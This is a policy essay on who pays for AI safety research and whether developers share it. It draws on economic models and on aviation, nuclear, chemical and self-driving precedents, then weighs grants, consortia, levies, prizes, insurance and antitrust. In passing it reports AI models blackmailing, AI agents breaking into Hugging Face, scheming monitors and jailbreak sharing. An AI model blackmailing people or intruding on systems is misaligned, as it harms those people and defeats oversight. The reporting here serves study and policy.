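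Suppose a bank would spend 10 on security on its own, and a partner offers information that would have cost the bank 4 to produce. If the information does the same job as that spending, the bank cuts its own spending to 6 and is as safe as before. If the information concerns attacks the bank had never considered, the bank may cut very little and end up safer. The bank can also end up less safe if the information leads it to underestimate how much protection further spending would add. In every case, a given level of security costs less than before, so both firms could gain from sharing. But each would prefer to receive information without giving any, and the authors expect the arrangement to fail unless someone adds an incentive to take part.

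*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models how security affects customer demand. Two firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Better security makes customers more confident and increases demand. A rival's information also makes further security improvements cheaper, so the firm makes more of them. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, and when one firm does more, the other does too. The benefits are larger when the firms' products are more alike, because rising demand relieves the pressure to cut prices, which is strongest between similar products.

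The models differ mainly in two assumptions. In Gordon and colleagues' model, shared information replaces some of a firm's own spending, whereas in Gal-Or and Ghose's it makes that spending more effective. Gordon and colleagues also assume that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits. They do this to study free riding by itself, and they note that a firm which gained customers from a rival's breach would have another reason not to share. Gal-Or and Ghose include customers' responses, but mostly in a way that favours cooperation, since firms in their model can gain by making the whole market more attractive.

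Both patterns probably occur in AI safety. A tested recipe for training data replaces work that a rival would otherwise have to do, so the rival can spend less. A new test that reveals deception gives every developer something to fix, and may lead them all to spend more. Neither paper checks its model against data on what firms did. Even in the optimistic paper's model, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society, and a government would have to offer them an extra incentive to share more.

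The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists several reasons why companies were reluctant to share information about cybersecurity. They feared breaking privacy or antitrust law, and a company that admitted to an attack might see its sales or share price fall. Competitors could also use the information without contributing any. Leaks made companies more reluctant. In January 2003 a security firm, NGSS, accused the government-sponsored reporting centre of passing its discoveries to possible competitors, and cut off relations with the centre.

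### Where companies held back

Self-driving cars are probably the commercial products most similar to AI models, as they run on machine learning and their makers compete to be first. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near misses. Such records could help every company make its cars safer, but the companies rarely share them.

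Some of the reasons were practical. Turning raw recordings into a useful dataset takes a lot of work, and the dataset contains much of what the company has learned about making its cars safe. Even teams within one company argued over who should have it. More importantly, the employees regarded safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors rather than something the public should have. Twelve interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the people who decide company policy may think differently. But the attitude makes sense in an industry where safety is a company's main selling point.

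An accident at one company does not necessarily hurt the whole industry. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened, and General Motors later gave up on the business. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept operating and later expanded. Waymo might have done even better without the accident, but its managers had little reason to conclude that a competitor's failure would ruin them.

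The chemical industry had a much stronger reason to cooperate. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning, and helped one another apply them.

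*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. It used the pollution records that American plants must file with the government to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than non-members. During those years no outside inspectors had to check what members did, and the association had no clear penalty for ignoring the codes, so a dirty company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change very little.

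The programme may have done more to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two thirds between 1988 and 1993. That estimate relies on a statistical method to account for companies choosing whether to join, and a different method could give a different answer. Still, the contrast is plausible, because an explosion makes the news and costs the plant's owner a lot of money, while few people other than regulators notice a slow reduction in emissions. Members seem to have cooperated where failure would have hurt them even without the programme.

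The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests that its members had come to see the lack of checks as a problem.

### Where sharing lasted

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

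The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA, whose staff remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People have since filed around two million reports.

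Airlines later began to pool much more detailed information, including data from flight recorders. MITRE, a nonprofit, combines it so that an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing any single competitor's record. Airlines have little to lose commercially by taking part, because they seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals, and a crash at one airline makes people nervous about flying with any of them.

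Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of this is due to shared reports. Aircraft, engines and warning systems improved over the same period, and no comparable country had all of these improvements without the reporting. Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found existing records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the same airport.

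Nuclear power has a similar history. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they realised what was wrong in about 20 minutes. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 nearly the same thing happened there at almost full power, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

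By the end of that year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO collects reports of faults and circulates the lessons. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, also inspect and rate each plant roughly every two years. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, because it thinks staff will be franker with inspectors if their comments stay private. It does announce them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, which puts peer pressure on companies with badly run plants.

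According to Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), companies put up with this because they believed the public would not tolerate another Three Mile Island, whoever was responsible. The law also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. For nuclear power, Congress has in effect set a minimum value of *d*, the weight that each developer in the worked example gave to its rivals' safety.

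Peer pressure alone was not enough, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left within months. The nuclear companies' joint insurer adds some pressure too, since it requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that ignored INPO would therefore risk higher costs and, eventually, closure.

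Annual emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Government rules became stricter over the same period, so INPO can't account for the whole decline. Companies also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns no money while it is shut down.

Nuclear companies may have cooperated only because most of them were local monopolies and couldn't take each other's customers. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that their safety did not get worse and, by some measures, improved. INPO also survived, which suggests that competition by itself need not destroy this kind of cooperation. But households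 don't know which reactor their electricity came from, so a company still couldn't win customers by running a safer plant than its neighbour.

### How AI compares

The table sets AI safety methods beside these cases. Its entries are judgements, and a few of them hide a lot of variation.

| | Does one firm's accident hurt the others? | Does better safety win customers from rivals? | Who can punish a firm that won't cooperate? | Who sees the information? |
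|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline incident reports | Yes | Very little | The regulator | Anyone, with names removed |
| INPO | Yes, and the law makes them pay | No | The regulator and the insurer | Members only |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | Very little | Nobody, in practice | The company and its trade association |
| Self-driving crash data | Not always | Yes | Regulators, but only for crashes the law says to report | Mostly the company itself |
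| AI safety methods today | Probably, if the accident is serious | Yes for everyday reliability, hardly for preventing catastrophes | Nobody | Whoever the developer chooses |

AI looks most like self-driving cars for methods that make products more reliable, and more like nuclear power for methods that only prevent catastrophes, except that AI has no comparable regulator or insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every working plant. The closest thing in AI is the access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a shared reputation will not be enough to motivate safety work without an outside check.

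A serious AI accident might also divide the industry instead of uniting it. After Three Mile Island, a nuclear company couldn't easily persuade the public that its reactor was fundamentally different. An AI developer might be able to set itself apart, as Waymo did, especially if it had spent years telling customers that its models were the safest.

Airlines and nuclear companies also gave up less by sharing than an AI developer would by publishing all its research. They exchanged accounts of faults, near misses and good practice. Boeing and Airbus have never had to publish their aircraft designs as they drew them, which is roughly what total research transparency would require of AI developers. These cases are therefore better evidence for sharing safety information than for opening up all research, and they provide little evidence about whether anyone would keep paying for expensive discoveries.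 The studies of patents and corporate science are more relevant to that question, even though most of the research they cover had nothing to do with safety.

Confidentiality is another difference. NASA removes names from reports and INPO keeps its ratings private because people had been unwilling to talk otherwise. Total transparency gives up this protection in the hope that outsiders will find problems that go unreported. It might work better in AI than it would have in aviation, because a public log of every experiment doesn't depend on people volunteering information, though it would still miss any worry an engineer decided not to mention.

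AI developers would find it difficult to copy this anonymity. Hundreds of thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics can file reports with NASA, so an anonymous report could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so if one of them anonymously reported a strange fault in a model of a certain size, its competitors could probably guess quickly which company it was.

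Lessons also stay useful for longer in the older industries. A reactor runs for decades, and what operators learned from a stuck valve in 1977 is still worth knowing. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a report that takes a year to collect, check and circulate could describe a system nobody uses any more. AI developers would have to share safety lessons much faster, which would leave less time to remove the details companies want to protect.

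In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. This is closer to incident reporting than to shared research, because a developer can warn the others about a new way around its safeguards without explaining how it trains its models. The agreement is voluntary, and the forum has announced no penalty for a member that withholds information, so in this respect it is more like Responsible Care in its early years than like INPO.

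## Who could pay for safety research once results are shared

If developers cut their safety research because they had to share it, someone else could pay for the lost research, or governments could make the developers pay. Both already happen on a small scale. Any such arrangement has to settle who chooses the research and how to stop people from letting others pay for it.

### Public grants

Governments usually pay for public goods out of taxes, because taxpayers can't opt out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs one of the largest funds for independent AI safety research. The fund's first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute can also offer recipients computing power and advice. When it announced the first 60 grants, the institute reported that it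 had received more than 800 applications and invited 101 full proposals.

Some of this money is private. The Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects the institute selects. OpenAI also said that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Such work is close to Arrow's description of basic research, which companies have the least reason to fund themselves.

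Taxes prevent free riding within a country but not between countries, because other countries can use the results of British-funded research. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Britain may gain enough to fund a few million pounds' worth of research alone, but probably not a few billion.

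Public money can also stop at short notice. In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has also awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI-related risks (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). A university can't easily keep a research team together on one-off grants.

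### Philanthropy

Donors pay for safety research because they want it to exist, so they don't mind if a developer uses the results for free. Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are among the field's main donors. They gave more than $600 million across all their causes in fiscal year 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but global health has received the largest share of their giving so far.

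The foundation Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also reports a forecast by the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers giving to all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1 percent went to AI safety, that would be about $400 million a year.

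Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, and asks what would happen if the leading developers lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Many safety donors hold AI investments, so their budgets could shrink just as developers were cutting their own research. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding might also be less valuable if AI had stalled.

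Donors with AI investments may have a conflict of interest too. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the impression of such a conflict. A few foundations provide much of the money, so their staff's mistakes about which research matters can affect the whole field.

### Industry consortia

In a consortium, the companies that benefit from research also pay for it. They can share the results with one another and withhold them from companies that don't join, which makes the research a club good. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest example in AI. Its director told Congress in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

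Everyone who was then a member of the Frontier Model Forum signed its March 2025 information-sharing agreement, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), other security weaknesses and improved safety procedures, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. It has published few details that outsiders could use to judge how much each member contributes. The full agreement isn't public, as an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out. It also suggests that the forum could pass unpublished safety research between developers, whose lawyers and press officers might approve this more readily than publication.

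Besides sharing what its members already know, the Frontier Model Forum funds new research through the AI Safety Fund, which its four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. In December 2025, the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One grant pays Apollo Research to build monitors that look for signs of scheming in AI agents. The fund will spend its remaining money on narrow, urgent problems.

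This is about a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in a single round, and it came from some of the world's richest companies as well as charities. Even if all members of a voluntary fund approve of it, each still has a reason to let the others pay. A developer may pay more readily when the research also helps its own business. In August 2026, for example, Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credit for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

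A bigger consortium might reduce its members' own research. In 1987, 14 American chip makers and the US government founded Sematech for joint research on manufacturing. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech led its members to cut their overall research spending by around $300 million. Much of that may have been money saved by no longer making the same discoveries separately.

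### Levies and required spending

A levy makes payment compulsory. Australian grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of most crops towards research, and the government adds to the fund. A farmer who finds a better way to grow wheat can't hide it from the neighbours, so few farmers would pay for the research on their own.

A levy could collect from each developer the 9.75 that was best for the group in the worked example. A much smaller levy might only replace what developers would have spent anyway, as outside research did in that example.

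The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, which would work much like a levy. At the starting rate of 5 percent, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing would owe $500 million, nearly 15 times as much as the Alignment Project's first funding round. Developers that did the research themselves would know their own models best, but would tend to choose research that also improves their products. A common fund could choose research that benefits the public more, but its staff would need enough expertise to resist self-serving advice from developers.

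The levy would fall most heavily on the developers that train the largest models, which seems fair if those models create most of the danger. But some developers might move their training to a country without the levy, unless other governments adopted it too.

### Prizes and patent pools

The sponsor of a prize chooses a problem and pays whoever solves it, and researchers choose their own approach. The method in the earlier example cost 10 to discover and was worth 4 to its discoverer and 35 to everyone together. If success were certain, a prize just above 6 would be enough to get the method discovered and published. If a researcher had a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to be more than 16, because a 50% chance of 4 + 16 is worth 10 on average, which only equals the cost.

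Prize sponsors have to define success in advance, which is difficult in AI safety. A prize for the lowest score on a known test could reward training on examples that resemble the test, which was the weaker of Anthropic's remedies for blackmail by its models. Sponsors could keep the test secret, but total research transparency would have to allow an exception. Researchers also need money before they win, so prizes suit developers better than universities.

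In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together and divide the fees. This works for technologies such as video compression, where a manufacturer needs hundreds of patents at once. Safety methods are hard to patent, so a pool would have little to license. Under total transparency, though, public logs would show which methods each developer used, so a fund might pay the discoverers according to use, much as collecting societies pay songwriters when radio stations play their songs. Developers would argue about who discovered each method, and a useful report of a failed experiment would earn nothing. But rivals could use the best methods immediately, and the discoverers would still get paid.

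### Liability and insurance

Liability for harm makes safety methods more valuable to developers, but each would still prefer that a rival pay for developing them. An insurer that covers all the developers has a stronger reason to fund the research, because it pays the claims whichever developer has the accident.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes this use of insurance. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He recommends that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. This would in effect require the developers to form a joint venture on safety research. In the earlier example, a mutual that covered all five developers for all the external harm would count the full benefit of 35, so it would have reason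 to fund both the method that cost 10 and the one that cost 25.

Trout expects such an insurer to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. But he concedes that it would not pay for speculative new ways to build AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. This speculative research could be the most important kind if today's methods fail on much more capable systems, so he regards public grants as essential.

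The mutual is unlikely to form by itself, because a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. Current AI insurance covers only small and medium accidents. Trout would also forbid developers to meet the insurance requirement through their own individual insurers, which would have no stake in rivals' safety. A company may take less care once somebody else pays for its accidents, so an insurer has to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more.

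Trout's main precedent is the nuclear industry. Three Mile Island's owners had liability insurance from an investor-owned insurer when the accident happened, and the industry founded its own mutual insurer only afterwards. Trout sees this as a sign that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at making companies cooperate, though stricter regulation may explain some of the improvement that followed.

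### Rules that make developers buy safety

A safety standard makes developers want methods that meet it. It can also remove the fear that a careless rival will undercut a careful company. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. Companies that switched had little to fear from competitors that didn't, who could no longer sell their products in Europe.

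But a standard doesn't make anyone responsible for discovering how to meet it. When the US Clean Air Act of 1970 demanded far cleaner cars, Corning developed a ceramic core for catalytic converters and sold it to carmakers. It could profit from the discovery because it had patents and a physical product. Under total transparency, if an AI developer found the first method to satisfy a new rule, its rivals could use that method for free. Each developer might therefore wait for another to do the work, and then tell the regulator that nobody knew how to meet the standard.

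A weak standard can even make products less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can add safety, and they share the revenue. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which they split equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds:

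developer's profit = 2 × (total safety) − (developer's contribution)²

specialist's profit = 2 × (total safety) − (specialist's contribution)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 1 unit of safety, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each earns 3. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, a level it already exceeds. The developer can then stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 anyway, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The developer's profit rises to 3.6. The specialist's falls to 0.36, which is still better than giving up the business.

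A rule that covers both companies can do much better. If the developer has to supply at least 1.2 and the finished product has to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. Both are better off than they would be without regulation, because the rule guarantees that each does the extra work the other wanted from it. The product is also safer.

Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful effect occurs across a wide range of assumptions. But the companies in their model add safety to a shared product and don't discover methods that rivals could copy. The result is therefore a warning about whom to regulate, and discovering such methods would still require separate funding.

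### The antitrust dispute

Developers that wanted to fund research together would also have to obey antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The three companies were also planning an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and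 Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them. The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make a subscription worth less. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They will have to show that several executives praising an essay on the same day amounts to an agreement. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

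Antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance. The government is already revising its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from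 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. A 2014 government statement says that companies can normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it a useful model for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, but notes that it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Since 1984, US courts have also had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of their venture face lower damages if they lose an antitrust case. Developers can therefore probably pool money for safety research without a waiver, but agreeing among themselves to slow down would be much riskier.

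Competitors can face antitrust suits even for sharing safety methods. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers over an agreement to share their pollution-control patents without charge. It alleged that they had used the agreement to avoid competing, so that no company would install better equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting this. Total transparency raises much the same worry, that no AI developer will hurry to invent a safety method if its competitors get it at the same time.

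Consortia limit free riding by excluding companies that don't pay, but excluding a company that needs the research to compete may break antitrust law. A consortium could avoid this by letting any company join for a fee based on its size.

### Disclosure rules that leave developers an advantage

A government could also choose a milder disclosure rule, so that developers keep more of their incentive to pay for safety research themselves. The simplest option is to delay publication. The table uses the worked example to show how much safety knowledge each developer ends up with for two kinds of safety method. The first kind wins customers, and rivals' failures don't matter to the developer (a rivalry weight of 0.5, with *d* = 0). The second wins no customers, but each developer values its rivals' safety as much as its own (no rivalry, with *d* = 1).

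| Rule | Method that wins customers | Method that prevents a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 19 | 9 |
| Publication halfway through the method's useful life | 12 | 24 |
| Immediate publication | 9 | 39 |

Delaying publication is a compromise that makes sense mainly for a regulator that can't tell the two kinds of method apart, since it isn't the best policy for either. Without any rule, developers would in principle keep secret the methods that bring in business and publish the ones that don't, which would be the best result for both kinds. But they might not get round to publishing, or might fear embarrassment. A requirement to publish could therefore do the most good for methods that bring in no business, where developers would also lose the least by complying.

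Requiring developers to share only with one another would not preserve much of their incentive to do safety research, since their closest rivals would still get everything, but it would reduce the risk of bad publicity and of helping attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's members have considered similar limits on sharing information about tests of whether AI could help create biological weapons. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers: information for the public, for trusted experts only, and for nobody outside the company.

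Disclosing results only to auditors best protects a developer's lead, provided the auditors keep them secret. Rivals would still pay to rediscover the same methods, although the auditors would know about them. A government could let auditors order the release of a method that prevents serious harm, and the discoverer could receive a fee from a common fund. The auditors would then have to judge what the method was worth, a problem that prize sponsors also face.

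A rule that required developers to share only their safety results would remove a commercial reward for safety work. At least for methods that customers notice, the rule would need to come with a levy or spending requirement to replace that reward.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Most of these policies need a definition of safety research. RLHF would be hard to classify, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that other safety measures may also advance capabilities or depend on them. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a model that can find and fix software flaws, a skill that also helps attackers exploit unpatched systems. The company is inviting research on whether training can improve defensive skills more than offensive ones.

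Developers would describe capability research as safety research if they had to spend a minimum amount on safety, and safety research as capability research if they had to publish their safety research. Combining the two requirements, as the AI Futures Project suggests, makes both kinds of mislabelling less attractive, because work counts towards the minimum only if the developer publishes it. A developer could still publish capability research that it no longer valued and call it safety research, and preventing this would depend on outside experts noticing and complaining.

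Grant-makers have an easier task, since they can decide case by case and don't need a definition that would hold up in court. They can also favour research with little commercial use, such as tests for rare but disastrous behaviour. If they do, they are less likely to fund work that developers would have paid for anyway.

### When AI does the research

All of these arrangements would be easier to afford if safety research got much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), an August study from Anthropic, suggests that using AI agents as safety researchers could make that happen. The agents worked on small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

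If agents cut research costs by 70 percent, the method that cost 10 and was worth 4 to each of five developers would cost 3, so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. Free riding would continue, but it would no longer prevent the discovery. The cost of the more expensive method would fall from 25 to 7.5. That is still too much for a single developer, but a small grant or prize could make up the difference.

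AI agents need computing power instead of salaries, and the leading developers have far more of it than universities or charities. Outside funders might have to buy it from the companies whose models they want to study, or persuade governments to require donations of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes. Agents would also make capability research cheaper, so safety methods could improve quickly and still fall behind capabilities.

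Prizes, like these agents, work best on failures that researchers can already measure, and the agents could compete for prizes around the clock. Public and charitable funders with small budgets could concentrate on finding new failures and designing tests for them, since that work may bring a developer more embarrassment than profit. Once a good test existed, the remedy might be cheap enough for developers to fund themselves.
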